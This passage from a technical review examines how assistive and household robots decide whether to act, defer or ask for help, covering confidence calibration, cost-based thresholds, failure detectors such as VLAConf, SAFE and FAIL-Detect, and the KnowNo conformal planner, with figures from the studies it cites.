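The F1 scores above come from comparing predictions with a fixed record of the day. In a real home, the robot changes what happens next by moving things. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, simulated a resident who reacts to the robot. If the robot moves a cereal bowl to the counter, for example, a language model determines whether the resident leaves it there, puts it back, or carries it to the table. They also tried a scripted resident who carries on with the day's plan and fetches whatever the robot has misplaced.

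SLaTe-PRO's F1 fell from 0.634 on the fixed record to 0.264 with the scripted resident and 0.216 with the reactive one. The F1 of STREAK, a newer predictor, fell from 0.677 to 0.296 and 0.002, respectively. The reactive resident performed about 2.6 times as many actions as they would have without a robot, because they had to undo so many of STREAK's moves.

When a robot acts on predictions of what people will do next, errors build up much as they do when it copies an expert's movements, because a misplaced bowl creates a scene that wasn't in the model's training data. The models retrained every five days, but by then the data included the disruption they had caused. SLaTe-PRO already acted only on predictions above a confidence threshold, so a threshold alone doesn't prevent errors from building up.

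Patel and Chernova's own method, GAP, did better. It first infers what the resident is trying to do, such as making breakfast, and then which steps remain. It acts only if its confidence is above a threshold, the timing is right and the resident has tended to accept similar moves. If the resident rejects a move, GAP waits a while before repeating it that day. With the reactive resident, GAP saved a net 17.7% of the resident's actions, while a robot given the resident's future actions in advance would have saved 44.4%.

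GAP's moves were still often wrong. With the reactive resident, 62% of its moves to help with a task in progress were right, and 53% of its moves to prepare for a later one. These numbers depend on how realistically a language model imitates an annoyed resident, and Patel and Chernova say studies with real users should check this. But the drop from the fixed record to the interactive test is so large that I would be surprised if it disappeared with real residents.

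### Correcting the confidence, then acting or holding

Some assistive devices have to predict what a person will do within the next second. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) is about one for people with tremor or ataxia (poor coordination of movement). The device supports intended movements and suppresses involuntary ones, so a wrong prediction can push a person off balance. When it doesn't intervene, it follows the person's movement.

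The study used EGTEA Gaze+, first-person recordings of 32 people in kitchens. A small neural network receives two seconds of data on gaze, hands and surroundings, ending half a second before the next action starts. It predicts which of 21 kinds of action comes next, such as reaching, pouring or cutting. The researchers trained it on 24 people, fitted the confidence correction on four others and tested it on the last four, then repeated this with two other splits.

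The network was right 40.2% of the time. Its ECE was 0.403, and since it was overconfident, its average confidence must have been about 0.8, or twice its accuracy. One of the corrections they tried was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores z by a number T before turning them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

With two options scored 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.98 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 2 and 0.73 at T = 4. A larger T makes the network less confident without changing its choice. Temperature scaling cut the ECE to 0.071, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.085. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve of any shape from raw to corrected confidence, cut it to 0.039. Accuracy stayed at about 40% throughout.

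The device acts if the corrected confidence is at least τ and holds back otherwise. To avoid switching rapidly on and off, it starts assisting when the confidence rises above one threshold and stops only when the confidence falls below a lower one. It also ignores further changes for a moment after each switch.

Gaus and colleagues also give a guarantee for the basic rule. If confidence above τ is never off by more than ε, then

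share of actions that are right ≥ τ − ε

At a threshold of 0.9 with ε = 0.04, at least 86% of the actions would be right. But ε has to hold for the predictions above the threshold, while ECE is an average over all predictions. An ECE of 0.039 could in principle come entirely from a gap of 0.78 between confidence and accuracy in the most confident 5% of predictions, which are the ones a strict threshold would let the robot act on.

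When the researchers replayed the recordings through the gate, 40% of actions were correct if the system always acted. That rose to around 65% when it acted about half the time, and to close to 80% when it acted a quarter of the time.

They also report that temperature scaling brought a "47% relative improvement" at a threshold of 0.5. That figure is the cut in errors, from 38% to 20%. The share of correct actions rose from 62% to 80%, a 29% increase. The corrected gate also acted less than half as often, so part of the gain came from holding back more. The recordings show people with smooth movements, and the calibration may not carry over to people with tremor.

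### Asking a language model the same question five times

A robot maker might prefer a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, to a network trained on one set of actions. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* (March 2026), Du, Bowman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small vision-language model, on EGTEA Gaze+ and a larger kitchen dataset. The model listed its ten best guesses for the next action, with a confidence for each. Its first guess was right about 16% of the time on EGTEA Gaze+ and 3% on the larger dataset.

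Asking the model five times, combining the answers and using agreement between the runs as the confidence made the first guess's calibration much worse. Its ECE rose from 0.24 for a single run to between 0.60 and 0.70, depending on how the answers were combined, and the larger dataset showed a similar rise. This method gives full confidence to a wrong answer if the model repeats it in all five runs.

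Simple voting had a calibration error of only 0.027 on EGTEA Gaze+ when Du and colleagues counted a prediction as right if the true action was anywhere among the ten guesses. That could help a robot decide what to ask about, but to act, it has to pick one guess. The study didn't involve a robot, and larger models may well do better.

### How accurate a model must be before its confidence helps

If a model is right only 16% of the time, its confidence may not separate good guesses from bad ones at all. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle studied this in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (May 2026), using three datasets for recognising what a person is doing. They trained the same kind of network on 5% to 70% of each dataset, three times at each size, and checked whether wrong answers tended to have higher uncertainty than right ones.

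They counted the ranking as reliable once the correlation between uncertainty and error was clearly positive in all three runs and varied little between them. The ranking became reliable at an accuracy of about 33% on GTEA (20 activities), 58% on EGO4D (7 activities) and 70% on iAssist (8 activities). These thresholds are approximate because so few training sizes were tested, and they differ enough that a maker would have to find the threshold for its own robot and chores.

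A model can pass the point and still have a gate that doesn't help. The full GTEA model was right 46% of the time, well above its point of 33%, but when the researchers removed half of the video frames, its gate left the error at 56%, the same as acting every time.

The comparison covered seven measures of uncertainty. Four use the network's output probabilities directly, for example how evenly they are spread or the gap between the top two. Two run the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and the last averages three separately trained networks. On EGO4D, all seven had AUROCs between 0.647 and 0.673. With thresholds set to give the same coverage, each of the other six led to the same decision as the simplest one at least 97.8% of the time.

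The choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of confidence measure. Swapping one simple measure for another changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The EGO4D model was wrong 36.5% of the time if it always acted, and 19.9% of the time if it acted only on the most confident 10% of its predictions. Even then, the robot would do only ten jobs out of a hundred alone and get about two of them wrong.

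Gaus and colleagues then connected the EGO4D predictions to a simulated robot that had to go left, right or straight through a narrow passage. As they loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352. At equal levels of autonomy, four of the uncertainty measures gave nearly the same collision rate. The researchers had assigned the seven activities to the three directions arbitrarily, so the simulation shows how recognition errors lead to collisions under simple assumptions, but its collision rates don't apply to a home.

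### Setting the threshold from costs

If the threshold matters this much, someone needs a principled way to choose it. Suppose an error costs C_err, deferring costs C_def, and the robot has confidence p. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_err, because the robot is wrong with probability 1 − p. It should therefore act if

(1 − p) × C_err < C_def

which rearranges to

p > 1 − C_def / C_err

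If an error is 20 times as costly as deferring, the threshold is 0.95. If it is 1,000 times as costly, the threshold is 0.999. The costs in this table are invented, with deferring always costing 1:

| Task | Cost of an error | Threshold | Expected cost of acting at confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a lamp | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Carrying a wine glass | 20 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Lighting a stove | 1,000 | 0.999 | 50 |

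With a single threshold of 0.95, the robot would ask about lamps when it is 90% sure, although asking is five times as bad as the expected harm from a mistake. The same threshold would let it light the stove when the expected harm is 50 times as bad as asking. A threshold of 0.999 would make the stove safer, but the robot would hardly ever switch on a lamp by itself.

One appliance can need two thresholds. If a pan is smoking and nobody is in the kitchen, waiting could lead to a fire, while wrongly turning the burner off would delay dinner. Deferring is then worse than an error, so the formula gives a threshold below zero, and the robot should turn the burner off however low its confidence score is.

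Gaus and colleagues use the same two costs to compare whole gates. The average cost per situation is

J = C_err × executed error × coverage + C_def × (1 − coverage)

If an error carries a penalty of 20 and deferring a penalty of 1, acting on the most confident 10% of EGO4D predictions and deferring on the rest gives 20 × 0.199 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.30, compared with 1.00 for always deferring. Letting the robot act on that 10% is better than always deferring only if an error is less than about five times as bad as deferring, which might be true for lamps but is unlikely for wine glasses.

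The formula for p works only with calibrated confidence. If a robot's confidence is 0.96 but its real chance of success is 0.70, it passes the threshold for wine glasses, but its expected cost of acting is 6 instead of 0.8. A maker with enough recorded outcomes could avoid this by trying every threshold and keeping the one with the lowest J, which requires only that the confidence scores rank actions well by their chance of success. But it would have to repeat the search for every chore with different costs. With calibrated confidence, the owner can change the cost of a broken glass and use the formula to get the new threshold.

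Calibrating confidence scores well enough for the stove's threshold is very hard. The best average calibration gap in *When to Act* was 0.039, 39 times the error rate of 0.001 allowed for the stove. By the small-sample bound, checking an error rate that low also takes about 3,000 attempts without an error. For the most dangerous chores, a ban like 1X's block on cooking is more realistic than a threshold.

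The formula also assumes that deferring carries a fixed, known penalty. When Gaus and colleagues had their simulated robot drive straight on instead of waiting safely, collisions rose substantially. A home robot that becomes unsure while holding a pot of boiling water can't simply freeze, so designers need to give it a safe way to stop before they rely on the gate to defer.

### Activities the model has never seen

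A gate can also fail because the model's uncertainty doesn't rise in a new situation. Gaus and colleagues left a random fifth of the activities out of training and tested whether the model was less certain about them. The AUROC for telling unfamiliar activities from familiar ones was 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on EGO4D, no better than chance on any of the three datasets.

On EGO4D, the model was more confident about unfamiliar activities than familiar ones, with averages of 0.738 and 0.663, probably because the unfamiliar activities looked similar to something it knew. A home robot that has only seen people take plates out to set the table might predict with high confidence that someone is setting the table when they are packing the plates to move house. A higher threshold wouldn't reliably stop the robot from acting on this mistake, because the wrong prediction can have higher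 confidence than many correct ones.

The score was more reliable when the images were poor but the activities were familiar. With half of the video frames missing, the EGO4D model's uncertainty still ranked its errors about as well as before, and the gate cut the error rate from 38.8% to 11.5%. Even with perfect ranking, reaching 11.5% would require the robot to defer in at least 30% of situations, so part of the improvement came from acting less often.

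Unfamiliar activities were easier to detect when the researchers left out the rarest ones instead of a random selection. Even then, the AUROC on EGO4D was 0.67, which means that a familiar and an unfamiliar activity would be ranked in the wrong order about a third of the time. The researchers recommend a separate mechanism for detecting new kinds of activity, and a cautious fallback whenever there is reason to suspect one.

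## Robot control models that estimate their own chance of success

A robot can correctly predict that you want the table cleared and still drop the plates, so it also needs to estimate its own chance of success. The obvious source for this estimate is the VLA model that controls its movements. Researchers have tried to derive it from the probabilities the model assigns to its movements and from the model's internal state. They ran most of their tests in simulation and a few on physical robot arms.

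### Averaging the probabilities of a movement

Some VLA models choose movements much as a language model chooses words. OpenVLA, for example, describes each small movement with seven numbers, six for the motion of the arm and one for opening or closing the gripper. For each number, the model spreads probability over a fixed scale of possible values and picks the most likely value. Zollo and Zemel turn the seven winning probabilities into a confidence by averaging them:

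c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇) / 7

Suppose the probabilities are 0.99 for the gripper and 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for the other six. Their average is 0.78, and their product, 0.14, is the probability of that exact combined movement. The average isn't the probability of any event, so nothing guarantees that a robot with a confidence of 0.78 will finish its task 78% of the time.

The probabilities a model gives to its movements may be related to its chance of success, because both tend to be higher in situations that resemble its training data. Low probabilities can mean that the scene is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

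Zollo and Zemel tested this with four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a tin of soup in a basket. They used four suites of ten tasks and ran each task from 50 starting positions, for 500 trials per suite. Including some compressed versions of OpenVLA, they tested 22 combinations of model and suite. They measured each model's confidence just before the robot's first movement, when stopping is safest.

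The results varied a lot. The last column of this table gives p(1 − p), the Brier score of a program that always outputs the suite's success rate, p.

| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
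| OpenVLA, 10 (longer tasks) | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

UniVLA's confidence scores were far too low. It failed in only 2.8% of trials, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of its expected calibration error of 0.162. OpenVLA's scores were probably too high on the longer tasks, with an average confidence of around 0.9 and a success rate of 53%.

In all 22 combinations, using the success rate as the confidence for every trial would have given a lower (better) Brier score than the model's own confidence did. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the success rate is known only after the trials and nobody had corrected the models' confidence. Still, a robot maker who counts past successes can get a better estimate than one who uses the model's probabilities without correcting them.

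### How confidence changes during a task

Zollo and Zemel found that this kind of confidence becomes more informative until about halfway through a task. The pattern held for two versions of OpenVLA on all three suites they tried. In the second half, calibration levelled off or got worse, in some cases returning to about where it began. The difference in average confidence between successful and failed runs was usually largest around the middle of the task.

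The late decline occurs because confidence in the next movement differs from confidence in the whole task. Once a cup has smashed on the floor, the chance of success is zero, but the model might still assign a confidence of 0.98 to withdrawing the arm exactly as it was withdrawn at the end of every demonstration.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), a study of failure detection, shows a milder version of this in simulation. OpenVLA missed an object it was supposed to grasp, then went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper.

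A gate therefore shouldn't use the same threshold throughout a task. Zollo and Zemel suggest adjusting it to the robot's progress, but they calculated progress as elapsed time divided by the total length of the run, which is known only at the end. A home robot would have to estimate its progress from the usual length of the chore or from what its cameras show. The confidence score may also be most reliable too late to be useful, because a robot halfway through moving a wine glass is often already holding it.

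### Rewording the instruction and correcting each part of the movement

"Pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" ask for the same thing, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model may give them different confidences. Zollo and Zemel used a language model to reword each instruction in 20 ways, then averaged the VLA model's confidence across the rewordings. The robot still acted on the original instruction.

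Averaging cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) by about 40% on two suites, including a drop from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial, and by 24% on a third. ECE fell by 7% for NORA and 3% for UniVLA, but rose slightly for MolmoAct. Brier scores barely changed. OpenVLA's fell from 0.150 to 0.145 on Spatial, which is still worse than the 0.142 that a constant confidence score would have had. Averaging thus helped match confidence to the overall success rate more than it helped distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

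On the Spatial suite, only 13% of the rewordings would have produced exactly the same first arm movement as the original instruction, although most differences were small and the gripper action was almost always the same. The averaged confidence is therefore partly about movements that the robot never makes.

Zollo and Zemel also found that some parts of the movement are better calibrated than others. ECE varied by up to a factor of two between the seven numbers. One possible reason is that almost every demonstration includes opening or closing the gripper, while few include a large turn of the wrist. A single Platt curve can't fix a gripper probability that is too low and a wrist probability that is too high, so they fitted one curve for each number and averaged the results:

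c = [g₁(p₁) + g₂(p₂) + … + g₇(p₇)] / 7

With OpenVLA and MolmoAct, this method consistently gave a lower ECE than a single curve, in some cases by almost 20%. It needs 14 parameters instead of two, and both versions were fitted on the same 100 trials. A household with fewer recorded outcomes might not have enough data to fit 14 parameters.

### Scoring how familiar a situation is

All of this requires a model that gives probabilities to its movements, and many newer models don't. A flow-matching model such as π0.5 starts from random numbers and gradually reshapes them into a smooth movement. It doesn't choose from a list of options, so there is no probability for the chosen option to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works for both kinds of model. It uses the model's internal state, the numbers the model computes from the image, the instruction and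 the arm's position before it produces a movement.

VLAConf measures how often something like the current state occurred in successful demonstrations. It does this with coin flips. The researchers give each moment of each demonstration 64 random values of +1 or −1, then train a small network to predict those values from the model's state. The values are random, so the best the network can do for a state that occurred n times is to output the average of the n values it saw. The more values it averages, the closer the result is to zero:

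expected value of (average of n flips)² = 1/n

A state that occurred n times scores 1/n, so one occurrence gives 1, four give 0.25, and 100 give 0.01. A low score means the situation is familiar. No two states are identical in practice, but the network treats similar ones as repeats. The formula is undefined for n = 0, so the method works in a new situation only if the network's output happens to be large.

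The score also takes account of the time step. An open gripper is normal before the robot grasps a cup and a bad sign after it has supposedly lifted it. VLAConf then takes the average or the maximum of the scores so far, u, and uses Platt scaling to turn it into a probability of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(αu − β))

Only this last step uses failures. In the main test with π0.5, the researchers fitted α and β on 50 labelled runs per suite and tested the result on the other 450. The model succeeded in about 91% of runs, so each fit used only four or five failures.

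The method assumes that a robot is more likely to succeed in a familiar situation than in an unfamiliar one. This is reasonable for a robot trained to copy successful demonstrations, but in a home it can make the confidence score too low or too high. A new tablecloth makes the scene unfamiliar without making a cup harder to lift, while a pan full of water may look just like the empty pan in the demonstrations.

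### Why low calibration error is a bad entry test for a gate

Huang and colleagues compared VLAConf with three alternatives on π0.5. They measured each method halfway through each run and averaged the results over three suites. One alternative always outputs the success rate from the calibration runs. DeepSVDD measures how far the internal state is from those typical of successful runs, and logistic regression fits a weighted sum of the internal state to labelled successes and failures.

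| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stating the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| Logistic regression | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

If a regulator allowed only robots with an ECE below 0.05, the constant score would pass and VLAConf would fail. Yet the constant score is useless to a gate because it never changes, like the 0.7 that the invented robot A always reported.

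With VLAConf's AUROC of 0.876, a confidence threshold could stop most failures and still let the robot act alone in most runs. Suppose that the scores for successes and for failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and that nine out of 100 runs would fail. A threshold that stops seven of the nine failures would also stop about 18 runs that would have succeeded. The robot would then act alone in about 75 runs, of which two would fail, so its executed error would be about 2.7% instead of 9%.

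A better entry test would require a Brier score clearly below p(1 − p) and a minimum AUROC on runs the maker didn't use for fitting. VLAConf's Brier score was 28% lower than that of the constant score.

A low ECE can also be misleading for methods that assess each run individually. With a newer version of OpenVLA, the rewording method had a lower ECE halfway through a run than VLAConf (0.028 versus 0.119) but a worse Brier score (0.165 versus 0.107). Always stating each suite's success rate gave a Brier score of 0.167, about the same as the rewording method's. Huang and colleagues explain that Platt scaling had pushed nearly all of the rewording method's scores close to the average. The rewording method was also about 11 times slower than VLAConf, at 0.71 seconds per estimate.

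VLAConf's own figures are somewhat doubtful because of how the researchers defined "halfway". LIBERO ends a run when the task succeeds, but a failing run continues to the time limit. The halfway point of a failed run therefore usually comes later than that of a successful one, and VLAConf's score depends on the time step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are retrospective. Gu and colleagues point out that on such data a detector could look perfect just by counting steps, so they compared all runs of a task at the same step.

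It's hard to tell how much this helped VLAConf. Without the time step, its Brier score on π0.5 worsened from 0.067 to 0.088. That might be because the time step helps to interpret the scene, or because it reveals which runs will fail.

### Calling an expert on one run in ten

Huang and colleagues tested whether acting on a confidence score improves the outcome, using 300 simulated runs, 30 for each of ten tasks. When the score indicated trouble, an "expert" controller took over briefly and then returned control to the control model π0.5. Working alone, the expert completed 97.7% of runs.

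Without help, π0.5 succeeded in 88.7% of runs. When an expert helped in the 10% of runs chosen by VLAConf, it succeeded in 94.7%, a gain of 18 successes from 30 interventions. Expert help in a random 9% of runs raised success only to 89.7%, and calling the expert at a fixed time in 9% of runs raised it to 91.0%.

However, the researchers chose which runs to help only after every run had finished without help. They ranked the runs by the highest risk score each one reached and picked the top tenth. They didn't look at which runs had failed, but nobody can tell in the middle of a chore how high a robot's risk score will go or how it will compare with other runs. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a test of live deployment.

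More help didn't improve the result. Success was 92.0% with VLAConf and expert help on 30% of runs, and 92.3% when the expert stepped in on every run. The fixed-time rule reached 94.0% with help on 27% of runs. With 300 runs, these differences could be due to chance. Taking over and handing back control may also disturb runs that were going well. If so, an unnecessary request for help would interrupt the household and could also make the task more likely to fail.

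### VLAConf on a physical arm and under changed conditions

Huang and colleagues also ran VLAConf on a physical robot arm for 151 attempts at three tasks. The last column again gives the Brier score from predicting the task's success rate for every attempt.

| Task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
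| Putting a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf's calibration was worst on towel folding, where a constant score of 0.5 would have done slightly better. A constant score was also slightly better on the other two tasks, although it has the advantage of hindsight, and about 50 attempts are too few to read much into small differences. The study reports no AUROC for the physical runs, so its evidence that VLAConf's scores distinguish failing runs from successful ones comes only from simulation.

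The simulated tests included changed conditions, such as different objects, layouts, lighting and camera angles. When objects were in new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 82% of runs and VLAConf's Brier score was 0.024, far below the 0.145 of a constant score. But the researchers refitted the Platt curve for each changed suite, using labelled runs from that suite. The results suggest that the familiarity score remains informative in new surroundings, but they don't show that the probability is right before anyone has recorded the robot's successes and failures there.

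Recalibration can also fail. In one of the changed suites, π0.5 failed in 3.4% of runs, and VLAConf's ECE and Brier score were both 0.034. Those figures are what would result if the score indicated almost certain success in every run, including the failed ones. The problem is clearer from the logarithmic penalty, which averaged 0.94 per run, or about 28 per failure. That corresponds to an estimated chance of failure of around one in a trillion. The likely cause is that the calibration runs contained too few failures to fit a sensible curve.

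### Alarms during a task

A robot could also raise an alarm when a run starts to go wrong, instead of estimating a probability of success. Gu and colleagues trained a small network, SAFE, to do this from the internal state of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It learns from whole runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment of failure. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

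The physical test of SAFE used a robot arm and 13 tasks, including closing a door, putting a knife on a plate and unfolding a cloth. Each task had 30 successful runs and 30 failed ones. SAFE was trained on ten tasks, with the other three held out for testing, and this was repeated with different choices of the three. The AUROC was 0.87 on new runs of the ten familiar tasks but only 0.64 on the three unfamiliar ones, where no other method tested did better.

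In the same test, the probabilities of movements were little better than chance at separating successful runs from failed ones. Four ways of combining them had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.59 on the familiar tasks and between 0.46 and 0.54 on the unfamiliar ones. They were also close to chance for OpenVLA in simulation. This is compatible with the results of Zollo and Zemel, who mostly measured calibration before the first movement, because a score can closely match the average success rate and still rank runs badly.

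Gu and colleagues had people watch recordings of failed runs and mark the moment when they would have taken over. In simulation, SAFE often flagged the failure before that moment. With one model, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. Nothing could have gone visibly wrong by then, so SAFE was probably detecting tasks or starting positions in which the model tends to fail. That would still be useful in a home, since the robot could ask for help before touching anything.

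The researchers choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 15%, and use a sample of successful runs to set the alarm threshold so that no more than 15% of successful runs should cross it at any point. This limit holds only if new runs resemble those in the sample. When the researchers applied thresholds from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones, the false alarm rate exceeded the chosen level in three of five sets of tests. Even 15% is high for a home, because a robot that would otherwise complete ten chores a day would stop needlessly about ten times a week.

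SAFE needs 30 examples of failure for each chore, which few families want to supply. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successes, and compared nine scores for it. The most consistent score uses a network that learns to convert camera features and joint positions from successful demonstrations into noise with a bell-curve distribution. Unfamiliar scenes tend to land far from the centre of the curve, and the score is the squared distance from that centre.

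FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing gives 50%. Both figures use the best-performing confidence score in each setting. They are somewhat optimistic, because a maker would have to choose a score before seeing the results.

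If a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, a detector that catches 76% of failures and leaves 76% of successes alone would stop about eight of the ten failing runs and about 22 of the successful ones. Nearly three out of four alarms would be false, and an owner who gets used to false alarms may start dismissing alarms altogether.

FAIL-Detect usually raised the alarm before an average successful run would have finished. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the score jumped when a part slipped out of the gripper, two arms dropped a hammer between them, or a fold went wrong. An alarm at that point can stop the robot from making things worse, but it comes too late to save a dropped glass. A rival method, which compares 256 possible movements at every step, typically raised the alarm only after a successful run would have ended. It also needed 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for FAIL-Detect's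 best score.

The physical tests also included small changes that would be common in any home. In the towel task, the researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it. In the spill task, they gave the robot a green towel, though it had seen only white and grey ones. The robot succeeded less often, and most scores, still using thresholds from the familiar setting, became less accurate. Some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones.

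Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some justification. Basing new thresholds on successful runs in the changed setting helped. In a home, someone would have to supervise the robot until it had enough successful runs there to set the thresholds, and perhaps again after a change such as new towels.

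## Asking for help with a statistical guarantee: the KnowNo planner

SAFE's alarm threshold comes from a sample of past runs. A robot can use the same statistical idea to decide whether to start a task or ask a question first. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. The paper's planner, KnowNo, handles ambiguous instructions. If you tell a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, a wrong guess could start a fire.

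### Five options and a cut-off

KnowNo gives the language model a written description of the scene and the instruction, and the model writes four different next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", labels the options A to E in random order, and asks the model which is correct. It uses the probability the model gives to each letter as the model's confidence in that option.

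The program then discards every option that scores below a cut-off. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person sees the remaining options and picks one, or stops the robot if none of them is right.

Scoring letters matters because a sentence's probability shrinks with every added word, so long options look less likely than short ones. Ren and colleagues also tried scoring whole sentences, with the same permitted error of 15%. In simulated tasks with vague numbers ("a few blocks"), where the options varied most in length, the robot asked for help every time when it scored sentences and 79% of the time when it scored letters.

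### Why the cut-off is the 341st score

KnowNo sets the cut-off with conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues started with 400 calibration cases, which are situations where a person has marked the correct option. Each case gets a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. For example, if the model gave the correct option a probability of 0.05, the score is 0.95.

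Next, the program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where N is the number of calibration cases, ε is the permitted error and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 cases and a permitted error of 15%, (401)(0.85) = 340.85, so k is 341. Call the 341st smallest score q. In a new situation, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

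Suppose q is 0.92, so the program keeps options with a probability of at least 0.08. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.60, the metal bowl 0.30 and each of the other three options at most 0.05, two options remain and the robot asks for help. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.94, the other four options share 0.06, so only the plastic bowl remains and the robot acts.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. In 341 of those positions, the score is no higher than q, so the program keeps the correct option. The chance of keeping the correct option is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

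This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If the model is poor, its correct options tend to have low probabilities, q rises, and the program keeps more options. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E, the plan was still right 87% of the time in the kitchen tasks described below, but the robot had to ask for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

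The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new situations. For any one set of 400 cases, the true rate will usually be between 81% and 88%, and a household would probably calibrate only once. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule, which gives a 99% chance that the true rate for the calibration set in use reaches the target. With 400 cases, this moves the cut-off from the 341st score to the 357th, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

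Many chores take several decisions, and each one affects the situations that follow. KnowNo therefore treats a whole chore as one calibration case and scores it by its weakest step, the one where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability. The guarantee then applies to the whole chore instead of to each step. However, this lowers the probability an option needs to be kept at every step, so the robot asks more questions.

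### Tests on a table and in a kitchen

The simulated tests used a robot arm, three blocks and three bowls, with 200 trials for each method and each kind of ambiguity. KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. It asked for help in 18% of tasks when the instruction used an unusual name for an object, 69% when it left the direction vague ("next to the bowl"), and 79% when it left the number vague.

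The main comparison was with Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a chosen level. It uses the same probabilities as KnowNo but assumes they are accurate. For some success rates, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set on the most ambiguous tasks. Another method ran the model with 20 different prompts and counted how often it chose each option. This method did well at some settings, but it took 20 times as much computing and sometimes never produced the correct option.

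Ren and colleagues then ran two larger tests on physical robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. The target was 75%, and KnowNo and Simple Set each had 50 trials. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched drinks and snacks, put things in drawers or threw them into the correct bin. The target there was 85%. The researchers set Simple Set's level so that it would match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, so the help rates are comparable.

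| Test | Method | Right plan | Task success | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67 of 100 tasks and produced 25 more correct plans than it did without asking, or about one more for every 2.7 questions. A household that gave it ten such instructions a day would get six or seven questions. Real households would probably get fewer, because the researchers chose many of the instructions to be ambiguous or potentially unsafe. People who live with a robot would also learn to give more specific instructions, such as saying "the plastic bowl" instead of "the bowl".

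### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo guarantees that the correct option is among those it keeps, at the chosen rate, averaged over situations like the calibration ones. (Statisticians call this rate coverage, but it isn't the same as a gate's coverage, which was 33% in the kitchen.)

The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. Ren and colleagues assume that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, but in the kitchen its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. As a result, the robot completed 76% of tasks, below the 85% target, even though 87% of its plans were correct. KnowNo therefore controls something closer to agreement than to task success. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to teams of robots but kept the assumption that every action succeeds.

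The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. If someone picked the wrong option in 5% of the kitchen questions, the share of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 84%, just under the target.

The most important omission for a gate is a separate count of how often the robot carries out a wrong action. If KnowNo drops the correct option but keeps two or more wrong ones, the person rejects them and stops the robot, which is a nuisance but does no damage. If it keeps only one wrong option, the robot carries it out. Both cases count equally towards the 15%.

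In the kitchen, 13% of plans were wrong and the robot acted alone in 33% of cases. The published success and help rates don't determine the executed error, which is how often the robot was wrong when it acted alone. It could be anywhere from zero, if the robot asked for help in every case with a wrong plan, to 39% (13/33), if it acted alone in all of them.

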